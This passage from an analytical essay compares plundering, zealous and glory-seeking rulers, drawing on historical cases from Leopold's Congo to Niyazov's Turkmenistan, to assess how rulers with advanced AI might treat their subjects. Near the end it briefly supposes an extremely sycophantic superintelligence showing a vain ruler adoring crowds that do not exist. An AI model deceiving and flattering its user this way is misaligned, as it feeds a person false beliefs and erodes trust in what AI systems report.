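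To test this, researchers use an *interaction term*, a variable that here equals 1 only when a government is both revolutionary and rich in oil. Its coefficient measures any aggression beyond the sum of the two features' separate effects. The invented numbers below show disputes started per 100 years.

| | Without much oil | Petrostate, no interaction | Petrostate, with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
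| Other governments | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Revolutionary governments | 20 | 20 | 35 |

In the middle column, revolutionary governments are twice as aggressive as ordinary ones, and oil makes no difference. In the last column, oil still makes no difference under ordinary governments, but it raises the rate of aggression under revolutionary ones from 20 to 35.

Colgan's findings follow the pattern in the last column. Oil alone had little or no effect, but revolutionary petrostates were more than three times as likely as other states to start a dispute. The Wilson Center's *Petro-Aggression*, a summary of a discussion with Colgan, puts the figure at 3.5 times the rate for states that were neither revolutionary nor petrostates. This figure includes the effect of revolution itself, so it overstates the effect of resources on a revolutionary ruler. In the invented table, the overall increase is 3.5-fold,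 but oil less than doubles the rate.

### Iraq, Libya and Colgan's critics

Most of the familiar examples come from a few countries. Iraq invaded Iran and then Kuwait. Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, continued the war for six years after Iraq offered to settle in 1982, despite opposition at home. Muammar Gaddafi sent Libyan forces into Chad and supported at least 30 insurgencies abroad. Kuwait had roughly as many people as Libya and at least as much oil and military hardware, but was far less aggressive. Colgan found no case of a petrostate leader losing power at home because of a foreign adventure.

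Other features of these countries may explain part of the difference. In the Wilson Center discussion, a speaker named Edelstein emphasised geography. Iraq, Iran and Libya were in insecure regions, whereas Hugo Chávez of Venezuela had strong neighbours and mostly confined himself to a "war of words". Hagerdal (2021) questions explanations based on regime type and notes that some of the aggressive oil states were also among the most frequent targets of American military intervention. The conservative Gulf monarchies were American allies, so their restraint might reflect foreign protection as well as modest aims.

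The price of oil matters too. Until about 1970, petrostates were about as likely as other countries to enter international conflicts. Hendrix (2017), in *Oil prices and interstate conflict*, reanalysed Colgan's work and found that petrostates became significantly more involved in disputes when prices were high. This strengthens the case that money itself affects aggression, because a price rise raises a government's income without changing its leader. But it leaves open whether the effect is limited to revolutionaries. PoliSciData summarises a separate study of pairs of countries from 1946 to 2001, in which oil production, reserves and exports were all associated with a higher risk of starting a conflict. That fits poorly with Colgan's finding that oil does little on its own.

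Even if Colgan is right, the interaction doesn't show that revolutionaries' wants grow with their resources. A poor revolutionary may want to conquer his neighbour just as much as a rich one does, but be unable to afford the tanks. The result fits premise 3 better than premise 2, since leaders' aims had more effect on what their states did when the states had more resources. Rulers with advanced AI might differ even more in how they act, because they would not need foreign customers, who give oil exporters a reason to keep the peace.

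Colgan's studies also measure conflict between states rather than massacres of civilians, and either can occur without the other. Kim's data include both oil income and revolutionary leaders, so they could be used to test whether oil makes revolutionaries in particular more likely to commit mass killings. But Kim used oil income only as a control, and found that including it hardly changed the estimate for revolutionary leaders. Nobody appears to have run the direct test, and with only 17 mass killings under revolutionary leaders, the result would probably be imprecise.

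### Motives hidden behind labels

These studies infer what a ruler wanted from the doctrine he professed, the way he took power or the resources his country had; none measures it directly. Saddam Hussein's Iraq is one of Colgan's main examples of petrostate aggression, and Harff classifies its secular nationalism as an exclusionary ideology. Saddam could have invaded Kuwait for its oil, for glory or to strengthen his hold on power, and neither classification shows which.

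The comparison groups are even less precise. Kim's non-revolutionary leaders include elected presidents, hereditary kings and generals, and no study separates rulers who mainly enriched themselves from the rest. The results can show that revolutionaries with harsh doctrines are more dangerous than an average leader, but not than a thoroughly selfish one. The studies also share data and definitions. Kim takes the list of revolutionary leaders from Colgan, and both the measure of ideology and the definition of mass killing from Harff, so an error in any of these could affect several findings.

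The lists of killings may also omit many caused by greed. Harff excludes killings in colonies and killings by private groups without the government's involvement, such as attacks on the Aché people of Paraguay. Those who killed for land or profit have often been settlers and companies. *Civilized Barbarism*, a study of 193 colonial wars between 1816 and 2003, suggests that the presence of settlers can harden racial attitudes and intensify violent competition for land and labour. If so, greed and ideology may reinforce each other in the cases that the other studies leave out.

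War, revolution and extreme doctrines also tend to occur together. All but one of the 37 mass killings on Harff's full list took place during or soon after a political upheaval, and 36 of the 76 revolutions in Kim's data happened amid internal armed conflict. Statistical controls can't fully separate these causes, because each can produce the others. If a leader starts a civil war because of his doctrine, controlling for the war hides part of the harm his doctrine did. But if years of fighting turn a moderate rebel into a fanatic, researchers may blame his doctrine for killings that the war would have caused anyway.

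## Plunderers and zealots compared in history

Trial records, accounts and orders can reveal more about why a particular ruler killed than statistics, which reveal little. They show what he stood to gain from a death and whether he carried on once the deaths began to harm his own interests. The rulers of Equatorial Guinea and Leopold II's Congo enriched themselves, while those of Nazi Germany and Khmer Rouge Cambodia followed a doctrine.

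### Rubber and hostages in the Congo

Leopold ruled the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908 and never went there. According to AM Digital's *Red Rubber*, he claimed two-thirds of the country as his private land. The inhabitants could not sell their goods to anyone else and had to deliver quotas at a price the state fixed. The quotas rose when demand for rubber boomed in the 1890s.

Congolese rubber came from wild vines scattered through the forest. Collecting it was slow and painful, and few people would do it for what Leopold's agents paid, so the agents took hostages. Understanding Slavery's *Colonisation and changes to Africa* quotes an account of an official who seized the women of a village and held them until the chief brought in enough rubber. He then sold them back for a couple of goats each and went on to the next village.

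Soldiers massacred communities that fell short of their rubber quotas. Officers suspected the soldiers of wasting ammunition and demanded a severed hand for every bullet spent, so a soldier who had missed, or had used bullets for hunting, could make up the difference by cutting a hand off a living person. The district commissioner Charles Lemaire recalled writing to the government that to gather rubber "one must cut off hands, noses and ears".

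Violence probably caused a minority of the deaths directly. While the men searched for vines and the women sat in stockades, nobody grew enough food. Hungry people fled and spread disease, and women had fewer children. Modern estimates of the fall in population range from 1.2 million to 10 million, according to *Atrocities in the Congo Free State*. Nobody took a reliable census until long afterwards. The higher figures also include children who were never born, so they are not counts of people killed.

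Self-interest only weakly limited the killing, even though dead villagers collected no rubber, because the men who used the terror did not bear the loss. Agents earned bonuses on the rubber they shipped and could move on before a district ran out of vines or people. At Abir, one of the largest concession companies, exports peaked in 1903 and collapsed within a few years. A plunderer has reason to preserve his workforce only if he expects to profit from it for a long time, and that reason protects the workers only if he controls his agents.

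Machines that gathered rubber would have removed the reason for the hostages and the severed hands. But Leopold would still have wanted the forest, most of which he had already declared his own, and people who hunted in it or cleared it for fields would have been in the way. He would probably have evicted them if that had cost less than working around them.

How they fared would then have depended on whether they needed anything from him. Most Congolese had fed themselves before he took control, so a ruler who ignored them would have done them little harm. People in a modern city depend on wages, shops and power stations, so they would be much worse off if the owner of those things ignored them.

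### Macías and the national treasury

Equatorial Guinea allows a comparison between two rulers of the same small country. Francisco Macías Nguema became its first president at independence from Spain in 1968, and his nephew Teodoro Obiang overthrew him in 1979. The lawyer Alejandro Artucio observed Macías's trial that year, and the International Commission of Jurists published his account as *The Trial of Macias in Equatorial Guinea* (1979).

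The court had a list of 474 named victims, which its chairman called merely indicative. *Francisco Macías Nguema* gives a range of 20,000 to 80,000 deaths in a population of 200,000 to 300,000, which means Macías killed between 7% and 40% of his people. About a third of the population fled abroad.

Macías enriched himself. He moved the national treasury to his home near the border with Gabon, set his own salary and awarded himself 8% interest on his savings. His pay rose from $17,200 in 1968 to about $10.6 million in 1978, more than 5,000 times what an average official earned. When he fled, he took suitcases full of money.

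But a ruler who cared only about money would have looked after the cocoa plantations. Poor conditions and deaths from repression led Nigeria to evacuate thousands of its citizens in 1975, which left nobody to harvest the crop. Macías replaced them with forced labourers, who numbered 25,000 in 1977 and worked about 12 hours a day for a food ration that did not cover their families. He also had canoes destroyed to stop people escaping, which deprived the islanders of fish. By 1979, the capital had been without electricity for more than a year.

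He was especially hard on educated people. Ten of the 12 ministers in his first cabinet were murdered. His regime executed about 75 teachers and education officials between 1969 and 1976, according to Human Rights Watch's *Well Oiled*. He also banned the word "intellectual". Educated people could have run the economy that paid him, but they could also have replaced him.

Macías is hard to classify as either a plunderer or a zealot. He proclaimed socialism and denounced colonialism, but Artucio struggled to define the regime as anything except the absolute power of one man. Artucio also concluded that the prosecution had not proved genocide, because the repression struck every ethnic group, nearly always on the pretext that the victims were political enemies. Fear of rivals explains more of the killing than greed or doctrine. Cruelty may have contributed too, since deaths in the prisons and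 labour camps regularly followed Macías's visits.

Some people died because he did not care about them. When cholera reached the remote island of Annobón, his government abandoned the inhabitants. They were no threat to him, and he apparently saw no reason to help.

### Obiang and the oil money

Obiang had been vice-minister of the armed forces under his uncle, Macías, and has now ruled for 47 years. After his coup, the killing fell sharply and schools reopened. The country was still very poor then, so wealth cannot have caused the improvement. Amnesty International's *Equatorial Guinea years of repression and rule of fear* (2019) describes torture, arbitrary detention and unlawful killings throughout his rule, but nothing on Macías's scale.

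Oil production began in 1991. Obiang called the oil "manna from heaven", and for two decades he had far more money than he could spend on himself. The table shows how some measures of welfare changed. The figures on child deaths come from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, and the others from Human Rights Watch's *Manna From Heaven*, a 2017 report on health and education.

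| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| National income per head | $330 (1991) | $24,304 (2012) |
| Infants vaccinated against tuberculosis | 99% (1997) | 35% (2015) |
| Women who died per 100,000 live births | 1,050 (1995) | 342 (2015) |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births | 263 (1971) | 109 (2010) |
| People without safe drinking water nearby | over half (1995) | over half (about 2015) |

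Income per head is uncertain because nobody knows how many people there are. International agencies put the population at 845,000 in 2015, while the government claimed 1.2 million, which would make average income almost a third lower. On either figure, the country could have afforded good clinics. In 2011, the government spent less than 2% of its budget on health, 3% on education and 82% on large construction projects.

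Little has changed since. Health, education and social protection together receive about 2% of national income, according to the World Bank's *From Wealth to Inclusion* (2025). The World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea* reports that the share of people in poverty rose from 58% in 2022 to 61% in 2025, while oil output declined.

The best-documented family fortune belongs to Obiang's eldest son, Teodorín, the vice-president. US Justice Department lawyers said he spent over $300 million on luxuries, including Michael Jackson memorabilia, between 2004 and 2011, according to BloombergQuint's *A Tiny Tyranny in Equatorial Guinea Sustained by Oil Riches*. Transparency International France's *Definitive conviction of Teodorin Obiang in France sends strong message* reports that France's highest appeal court upheld his conviction and the confiscation of about €150 million in assets. He says he made his money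 legally.

The state took in roughly $45 billion from oil and gas between 2000 and 2013, so those luxuries cost less than 1% of that revenue. The family's real share must be much larger, because companies it partly owned won big public contracts and much of its wealth is probably hidden. Still, as premise 1 predicts, mansions and sports cars could not have used up the money. Much of the surplus went to contractors and prestige projects, including a new capital in the jungle, rather than to the sick.

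Neglect of this kind can kill as many people as terror, even if the ruler wants none of them to die. In 2010, 9 of every 1,000 children died in Oman, another oil state, compared with 109 in Equatorial Guinea. If about 30,000 children are born in Equatorial Guinea each year, which is a rough guess, that gap amounts to 3,000 deaths a year. Malaria and a worse starting point would explain part of it. If better spending could have prevented half of these deaths, neglect killed 15,000 children in a decade, not far below the lowest estimate of deaths under Macías.

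A comparison with countries of similar income may be too harsh, though. Eibl and Hertog (2023) point out in *From Rents to Welfare* that oil inflates national income, so an oil state looks worse next to countries that grew rich in other ways than it would next to a version of itself without oil. Equatorial Guinea might have had even worse hospitals without oil. Obiang's government did some good with the money, but it could have done far more with almost no sacrifice by his family.

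### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that advanced AI could put every government in Obiang's position. Their reasoning is as follows.

1. Powerful organisations invest in ordinary people mainly because those people produce revenue or can threaten their power.
2. A government that lives on oil needs little revenue from its people, so it gains less from schools and clinics.
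3. AI that replaces workers would give governments and companies an income that needs even fewer people, because machines could also do the work of clerks and soldiers.
4. Oil eventually runs out, which gives its owners some reason to prepare their people for other work, but AI does not run out.

Drago and Laine use Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Equatorial Guinea with Oman. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s. Each had a single autocrat for decades and received just over $8,000 per head a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. But in Oman, Sultan Qaboos built up public services quickly, and child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010.

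Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rebellion. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's rulers faced organised movements that wanted to take over the state, and welfare was a way to win away their supporters. Comparing oil states worldwide, Eibl and Hertog find that those facing such a threat had secondary-school enrolment about 15 percentage points higher than the others over the following 15 years. They expected no such effect from separatists, who want their own state and are harder to buy off, and the effect does seem limited to movements that sought control of the central government.

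So the sultan may have shared his wealth out of fear rather than because he had enough for himself. A ruler with an army of obedient machines would have no such fear. Drago and Laine therefore consider revolt an unreliable protection. They put more hope in strong democratic institutions, like those Norway had before it found oil, and in economies that still need human work.

The argument goes too far if it implies that rulers never support people they do not need. Most of the states with the largest oil incomes per head share a good deal with their citizens, though Equatorial Guinea is an exception. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work, yet the governments provide generously for citizens. Eibl and Hertog would reply that welfare programmes, once established, are dangerous to withdraw. Kinship, religion and the wish for respect may also motivate rulers, and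 could survive automation. These motives might not extend very far, since the foreign workers receive much less.

### The Khmer Rouge

Cambodia's communist Khmer Rouge took the capital, Phnom Penh, in April 1975. Within days they drove its inhabitants into the countryside, and soon abolished money, markets and private property. Their leaders ate better than the people they starved but, unlike Macías, did not build up private fortunes while in power.

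The historian Ben Kiernan estimated that 1.67 million of 7.9 million Cambodians, or 21%, died in less than four years. Other estimates range from about 1.5 million to more than 2 million. Executions account for perhaps half of the deaths, and hunger, overwork and disease for the rest.

The party distinguished "base people", peasants from areas it had held during the civil war, from "new people", who had mostly lived in the cities. Kiernan estimates that 16% of base people and 29% of new people died. About half of the ethnic Chinese died, as did almost all the Vietnamese who had not left. Cadres told the new people that keeping them was no gain and losing them was no loss. An indifferent ruler would not have marched the new people out of homes where they were supporting themselves, even though the slogan sounds like such a ruler's reasoning.

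The killing also damaged the regime. It planned to raise rice yields steeply and pay for industry with the exports, but it executed many educated people or sent them to dig canals, and it took rice from workers who were already starving. It then turned on its own members. Guards and interrogators at S-21, a prison in Phnom Penh, killed at least 12,000 people, many of them soldiers and party officials.

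In 1978, while fighting a border war with Vietnam, the Khmer Rouge leadership massacred its own troops and civilians in the zone next to the border because it suspected them of treason. Some survivors fled to Vietnam and came back with its army, which captured Phnom Penh in January 1979, two weeks after launching a full-scale invasion.

Neither this nor Macías's destruction of the cocoa industry was profitable. Pol Pot, like Macías, may have been trying to eliminate rivals. They differed more clearly in whom they killed. Macías mainly killed people he thought might oppose him, whereas the Khmer Rouge followed a doctrine that led them to target whole classes and nationalities, including people who had no political influence and no idea what they had done wrong.

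### The deportations of 1944

Nazi Germany is the standard example of a regime that put killing ahead of winning its war. Lucy Dawidowicz argued in *The War Against the Jews* (1975) that Hitler was fighting two wars, and that the one against the Jews sometimes took priority over the military one. The deportations from Hungary in 1944 seem to support her argument. Between mid-May and early July, Hungarian gendarmes and a small German staff under Adolf Eichmann deported about 437,000 Jews, nearly all to Auschwitz, where the SS murdered most of them on arrival. During those weeks, the Allies landed in Normandy and the Soviet army broke through in Belarus.

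Other historians doubt that the deportations hurt the war effort. Peter Hayes argues in his 2017 book *Why?* that they used far too little of the railways' capacity to matter. The Hungarian deportations took about 147 trains over eight weeks, or fewer than three a day, when the German railways were running roughly 20,000 trains a day.

Christian Gerlach and Götz Aly emphasised material motives in *Das letzte Kapitel*, their 2002 book on the murder of Hungary's Jews. Germany wanted workers for aircraft factories, and the Hungarian state wanted Jewish property. The SS selected perhaps a quarter of the deportees for forced labour. But Germany gained almost nothing by fetching children and old people from another country to kill them.

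The loss of workers is better evidence for Dawidowicz than the trains. In November 1943, SS and police units shot about 43,000 Jewish prisoners in two days at camps near Lublin, where many had been making goods for the German army. Even in this case, Himmler had a security motive, since prisoners had recently revolted at the Sobibor death camp.

Some Nazis were also willing to bargain. In the spring of 1944, Eichmann offered to release up to a million Jews in exchange for 10,000 trucks. Historians disagree about whether he meant it, and the deportations went ahead while his messenger was travelling. A separate ransom deal did save nearly 1,700 people.

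The claim that the Nazis sacrificed military victory to carry out the deportations of 1944 is therefore weak. It is much clearer that they killed hundreds of thousands of people who posed no threat to them, for little or no gain, when doing so took few resources. This finding is more relevant to a ruler with advanced AI, who could kill with even fewer resources and so could do it even if his hatred were too weak to make him give up a war.

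### What a victim could do to be safe

These rulers differed in what a person could do to stay alive. A Congolese village could gain some safety by delivering rubber, though the quotas were often impossible to meet. Under Macías, staying out of politics helped, and a third of the population survived by leaving. Under Obiang, most people who keep quiet have more to fear from a lack of medicine than from soldiers. Jewish children in Hungary could offer nothing that would have satisfied the Nazis, and distance did not protect Jews elsewhere. In July 1944, when ships were scarce, German forces took about 1,700 Jews from the Greek islands of Rhodes and Kos and sent them on a journey of more than three weeks to Auschwitz.

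With advanced AI, no one would need to collect rubber, so people could no longer stay safe by collecting it. Silence might no longer reassure a frightened ruler if his AI systems supposedly detected disloyal thoughts, and if he controlled the whole world, there would be nowhere to flee. A ruler like Macías could then become almost as dangerous to the people he feared as a zealot is to the people he hates.

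People whom a ruler merely neglects can sometimes get help from others. Obiang's government accepted foreign aid, although officials abused some of it. The American oil company Hess helped pay for a ten-year teacher-training programme. An egoist has little reason to refuse such help if it takes nothing from him and doesn't strengthen his opponents. The Khmer Rouge turned away most foreign aid while Cambodians starved, because they regarded dependence on outsiders as a betrayal of the revolution.

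## Rulers who want glory and a legacy

A ruler could buy all the food, houses and medicine he wanted and still have most of a vast fortune left, but some rulers also want to be admired or remembered. Obiang's new capital in the jungle may be an example. These desires are selfish, and they may have no limit, so a ruler with no ideology could want as many planets as any zealot.

### Four motives

A ruler who wants admiration may measure it by the number of his admirers. Twenty billion admirers on two planets would then be worth twice as much to him as ten billion on one, so he would have a reason to populate every planet he owned. If he cares only about the opinion of people he respects, a few hundred might be enough. Either way, he needs people only to exist and praise him, not to be free or happy.

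A ruler needs few resources to be remembered, since a book or a gravestone can preserve a name for centuries. But a dead ruler cannot control the people who come after him. Extra resources would help him mainly by letting him constrain those people, perhaps with AI systems that guarded his monuments and taught his version of history. He therefore has a selfish reason to want lock-in, which would harm later generations.

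Abundance cannot give everyone high rank. A ruler who wants to outrank his rivals therefore has a lasting reason to hold them down, though he can ignore anyone too weak to compete.

A ruler who wants to live forever first needs research into life-extending treatments. Once those exist, more resources only give him larger reserves and stronger defences. Other people matter little to this goal unless he fears them or needs their bodies.

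On 3 September 2025, a microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping talking about living longer. Putin's interpreter said that "human organs can be continuously transplanted" and that people might even achieve immortality, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin and Xi Caught on Hot Mic Discussing Longevity and ‘Immortality’* (2025). Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Stopping the clock* (2025) reports that Xi mentioned forecasts that some people born this century could live to 150. Putin later confirmed the conversation, according to Al Jazeera's *Putin and Xi caught on hot mic talking about living to 150* (2025).

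Small talk between two 72-year-olds is weak evidence of what either would sacrifice for a longer life, and most people would like one. Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) points out that replacing one organ after another is unlikely to help, because ageing affects the whole body. If it did help, a ruler would need donors until laboratories could grow the organs. After that he would not need to harm anyone for their organs, but his subjects could no longer count on his death to end his rule.

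### Niyazov's statue and his hospitals

Saparmurat Niyazov ran Turkmenistan, a gas-rich country of about 5 million people, from 1985 until his death in 2006. In 1998 he put up an arch in the capital, Ashgabat, topped with a golden statue of himself that turned to face the sun. The whole monument was 75 metres high, according to the Polish research institute OSW (2010).

In 2001 Turkmenistan's president, Saparmurat Niyazov, published the *Ruhnama*, a book of spiritual guidance. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that even people taking a driving test had to read it, and that shortly before he died Niyazov suggested its readers would go to heaven. IWPR's *Compulsive Reading in Turkmenistan* adds that schools spent 15 minutes of every lesson on the book and public employees had to pass a test on it.

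Rechel and McKee (2007), in *The effects of dictatorship on health*, describe Niyazov's cuts to medical care in the same years. In January 2004, he ordered 15,000 health workers dismissed, about a third of the total, and planned to replace them with untrained conscripts. Soon afterwards he announced a $12 million health ministry building shaped like a snake, the symbol of medicine. In February 2005 he ordered every hospital outside Ashgabat, the capital, to close, although about 90% of the population lived outside the city, according to Human Rights Watch (2005). He reportedly said that sick people could come to the capital. After foreign protests, officials did not fully carry out the order.

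He could have built the monuments without making these cuts. At 3% interest, the $3 billion fund he reportedly controlled at a German bank would have earned $90 million a year. That is $6,000 for each dismissed worker, probably several times a nurse's pay. So most of the harm came from neglect, as it did under Obiang.

But the desire to look good may have made the neglect worse. In 2004, according to opposition groups, health officials secretly banned doctors from diagnosing tuberculosis, measles, cholera and other infectious diseases, to convince foreigners that the country had none. The government still published tuberculosis figures, so the ban cannot have been complete. Officially, 14 of every 1,000 babies died in infancy, while UNICEF's estimate for 2005 was 81. A ruler who wanted only money would have had less reason to hide an epidemic.

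Niyazov largely failed to control how people remembered him. His successor, Gurbanguly Berdymukhammedov, took down the arch in 2010 and gradually replaced the *Ruhnama* with his own books on subjects like medicinal plants and racehorses, according to Eurasianet's *Turkmenistan*. The statue went back up a year later on the edge of the city, The Moscow Times' *Turkmenistan Resurrects the Late President's Gold Statue* reports. A ruler whose machines still followed his orders after his death could have kept the statue in the centre forever.

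### A palace and a basilica

Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist ruler of Romania, used the damage from a 1977 earthquake as an opportunity to rebuild central Bucharest around an enormous palace. RFE/RL's *Ceausescu's Grand Vision* puts the cost at $4.3 billion and says that the project razed more than 10,000 houses and displaced more than 50,000 people. Bucharest.ro cites estimates ranging from 9,000 to 40,000 buildings razed and from 40,000 to 57,000 "people or families" displaced. More than 100,000 people worked on the palace, according to *Palace of Parliament Building* by Romania's Chamber of Deputies. A firing squad executed Ceaușescu in 1989, before the palace was finished.

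While the palace was being built, Ceauşescu exported Romania's food to pay off its foreign debt. Each family could use only one 40-watt bulb, according to Country Studies. EBSCO's *Nicolae Ceauşescu* gives an estimate of at least 15,000 deaths a year from this austerity, and attributes the debt to failed industrial projects as well as lavish building. The palace was therefore only one cause of those deaths, but it took labour and materials from people who were cold and hungry.

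Félix Houphouët-Boigny, the president of Ivory Coast, built the world's largest Catholic church in the village where he was born. Its stained glass includes his portrait. The basilica cost about $200 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lavish Church Looks Out at Ivory Coast Poverty* (1989), at a time when the country's standard of living had halved in five years. Houphouët-Boigny said it cost $134 million and that he had paid for it himself, and he asked how such a sum could have ended his country's crisis.

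He had a point, since $134 million was about $13 per Ivorian, but it could still have paid for clinics. Pope John Paul II agreed to consecrate the church only if Houphouët-Boigny built a hospital beside it. The New Statesman (2008) reported that only the foundation stone was there, although the money for it had reportedly been in a Vatican account for 15 years.

Both men wanted a colossal building, but the basilica did far less damage than the palace. It stood on a former palm plantation, and its owner apparently paid for most of it from his cocoa estates. How much a monument harms people depends largely on who pays for it and who is in the way. Construction machines would solve the problem of who pays, but residents would still be in the way if the ruler wanted his monument in the middle of a city, where people would see it.

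### Napoleon in 1813

A conqueror's glory requires someone to defeat. In *Memoirs of Napoleon Bonaparte*, his former secretary Bourrienne recalled that Napoleon imagined France "dictating laws to the rest" and his name resounding in the ears of posterity. In June 1813, after his disastrous invasion of Russia, the Austrian minister Metternich met him in Dresden and asked him to give up most of his conquests in return for peace. Napoleon would have remained emperor of France, but he refused, and Austria joined the war against him.

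Two months later he won the Battle of Dresden. According to Napoleon & Empire, about 10,000 of his men were killed or wounded, and around 38,000 enemy soldiers were killed, wounded or captured. He abdicated the following April. In terms of the earlier model, he gambled a very large sure share for a chance at more.

Metternich's account of the meeting suggests another explanation. In it, Napoleon says that hereditary kings can lose 20 battles and still return to their capitals, but that his reign will end on the day he is no longer feared. If he meant this, he needed victories to keep his throne, and Metternich's offer was not safe to accept. A ruler whose machines guaranteed his throne would not need victories to keep it. If he wanted victories for their own sake, he might find little glory in crushing people who could not resist, and might even arm them to get a better fight.

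### Loyalty, repression and flattery

Social scientists have mostly explained the behaviour of such rulers as a means of holding on to power, which is how Napoleon explained his own. In *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian*, the economist Wintrobe (1990) assumed that a dictator stays in power by buying loyalty and using repression. A "tinpot" dictator wants only enough power to keep his palaces and Swiss bank accounts, while a "totalitarian" one wants as much power over the population as he can get.

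Suppose a tinpot needs 100 units of power, and each unit of loyalty or repression provides one. If he has 40 units of loyalty, he needs 60 of repression. If the economy grows and loyalty rises to 70, he can cut repression to 30, and if the economy shrinks and loyalty falls to 20, he has to raise repression to 80. A totalitarian has no fixed target, so he adds repression until one more unit would lose him as much power through disloyalty as it gained him. Growth gives him more loyalty, so he represses more. Times Higher Education's *Purge to succeed* describes one application of the model, in which the Shah of Iran made a tinpot's classic mistake by relaxing repression as the economy got worse.

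In Wintrobe's model, a tinpot wants only so much power while a totalitarian always wants more, which is close to the contrast between greed and zeal. But the model doesn't require the totalitarian to have a doctrine. *The economics of dictatorship* says that totalitarians care what is in people's minds and tinpots mostly don't. A ruler who wants admiration also cares what people think. If advanced AI made his country rich, he might respond as Wintrobe's totalitarian would, even though his motive was vanity.

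Repression also makes people hide their discontent, so a dictator cannot tell who is loyal. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) traces this problem to Wintrobe. *Cults of personality, preference falsification, and the dictator's dilemma* (Crabtree, Kern and Siegel, 2020) proposes that a personality cult helps to solve it. Praising a leader is unpleasant for people who despise him, but easier for those who are loyal and those who have few scruples. A dictator can use both kinds of people in different jobs.

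Some invented numbers illustrate the test. Suppose any official values a government post at 5, and on the same scale the humiliation of reciting absurd praise is 1 for a loyal official, 2 for an unscrupulous one and 8 for an honest sceptic. The sceptic gives up the post and the others stay. If the praise were milder and half as humiliating for everyone, the sceptic would stay too, so a cult has to be extravagant to drive out sceptics. If it were three times as humiliating as the original praise, only the loyal official would stay.

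Crabtree and colleagues apply their model only to the elite, so it does not explain why Niyazov wanted schoolchildren to read his book. *How to Build a Cult of Personality* explains his cult as a method of dominating a whole society, partly through loyalty tests and partly through his constant presence in daily life.

### If the ruler no longer needs the cult

If a personality cult is only a tool, a ruler with an obedient machine army should lose interest in it, because he would have no officials to test for loyalty and no crowds to intimidate. But if he wants admiration for its own sake, he could spend far more on it once he was safe.

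The cases support both explanations. Berdymukhammedov may have replaced one cult with another because each new ruler has to find out who is loyal to him personally, but a vain man would have done the same. Critics of the basilica told Time that Houphouët-Boigny hoped the pope's visit would win him a seventh term. But he also wanted his body to lie in state under the dome, according to The Seattle Times' *Basilica Rises In Ivory Coast* (1990), and that could not have helped him keep power. The basilica was a risky way to win support, if that was his aim. By August 1990, when it was finished but the pope had not yet visited, public servants were regularly striking, protesters were demanding a fairer economy, and many people considered the building a folly.

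A ruler may build statues almost entirely to frighten his opponents but also enjoy them slightly. Like the ruler who cares only faintly about a cause, he may spend nothing on that enjoyment while he is in danger, and most of his surplus on it once he is secure and has all the comforts he can use. Evidence that today's personality cults are useful to dictators is therefore only weak evidence that the cults would fade once dictators were secure. Researchers could learn more by checking whether cults have shrunk when rulers became safer.

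### Admirers who have no choice

Everyone else's fate would depend on whose admiration the ruler wanted. If forced praise satisfied him, he would need a population to provide it. He might raise children to worship him, edit adults' minds or create digital admirers, and he would want a larger following as his resources grew. He might keep his followers comfortable because he liked cheerful crowds, but he would have no reason to care about any misery they could hide.

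If praise from machines without feelings were enough for a ruler who wants glory, he would not need people. They would then depend on his having some faint kindness, as the subjects of any indifferent ruler do. He might not know that his admirers were machines. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that an extremely sycophantic superintelligence might reshape reality to match what its user expects. Its example is a religious fanatic, but the same system could show a vain ruler adoring crowds that did not exist. That would satisfy him harmlessly, unless he also expected to see his critics suffer.

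Some rulers might value only admiration that people were free to withhold. The philosopher Hegel argued in 1807 that a master gets little satisfaction from the recognition of a slave, because he does not regard the slave as an equal. A ruler who felt this way would have a selfish reason to govern well and let people criticise him. This is the most hopeful case, but it is fragile, because a ruler who could punish people would have trouble telling admiration from fear. He might respond by testing his subjects and punishing those he suspected of pretending.

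### Leaders who become the doctrine

Some leaders have made admiration for themselves part of an ideology. Althaus and colleagues think narcissism plausibly drives such people to invent fanatical doctrines or repackage old ones. Hong Xiuquan, who led the Taiping Rebellion, taught that he was the younger brother of Jesus. For his followers, serving the cause and glorifying him were the same thing, so no one could tell from his spending which he cared about more.

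Premise 1 is probably false of rulers like these, and the competition for power may favour them. They are stronger evidence against the claim that selfish people would be content with a few planets than against the claim that zealots are the more likely source of deliberate, endless suffering. Niyazov wanted readers and Houphouët-Boigny wanted pilgrims, and keeping people in permanent pain would have served neither aim. This difference from zealots disappears if a ruler's doctrine makes it a sin not to admire him, because he then has heretics to punish. His followers may keep punishing them after he dies.

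## Whether zealous regimes and rulers cool

Several regimes that killed people for a doctrine later stopped, though they kept its slogans and portraits. If zeal usually fades like this, a zealot with advanced AI might do terrible harm for a few decades and much less afterwards. That would make the long-run difference between him and a selfish ruler smaller.

### Thermidor

This kind of cooling is usually called Thermidor, after a month in the French revolutionary calendar. On 26 July 1794, Maximilien Robespierre, the dominant figure of the Terror, told the National Convention that it contained traitors but did not name them. Nearly 1,400 people had been guillotined in Paris in the previous seven weeks, so any deputy with enemies could imagine being next. The following day, 9 Thermidor, the deputies had Robespierre arrested, and he was executed the day after. Over the next few months they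 released thousands of prisoners and closed the Jacobin Club, his political base. Some of the plotters had been as ruthless as Robespierre, including Joseph Fouché, who had overseen mass executions in Lyon. They turned on him to save their own lives, and the Terror ended largely as a side effect.

The historian Crane Brinton generalised from this in *The Anatomy of Revolution* (1938), which compared the English, American, French and Russian revolutions to a fever. Moderates replace the old regime and then lose power to extremists. The extremists' rule of terror and virtue exhausts everyone, and people go back to wanting money, comfort and amusement. The American Revolution fits this pattern poorly because it had no comparable terror. Russia also fits poorly. Brinton dated its Thermidor, the start of the recovery, from 1921, when Lenin allowed private trade again, but Stalin's collectivisation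 of farms and Great Purge later killed millions.

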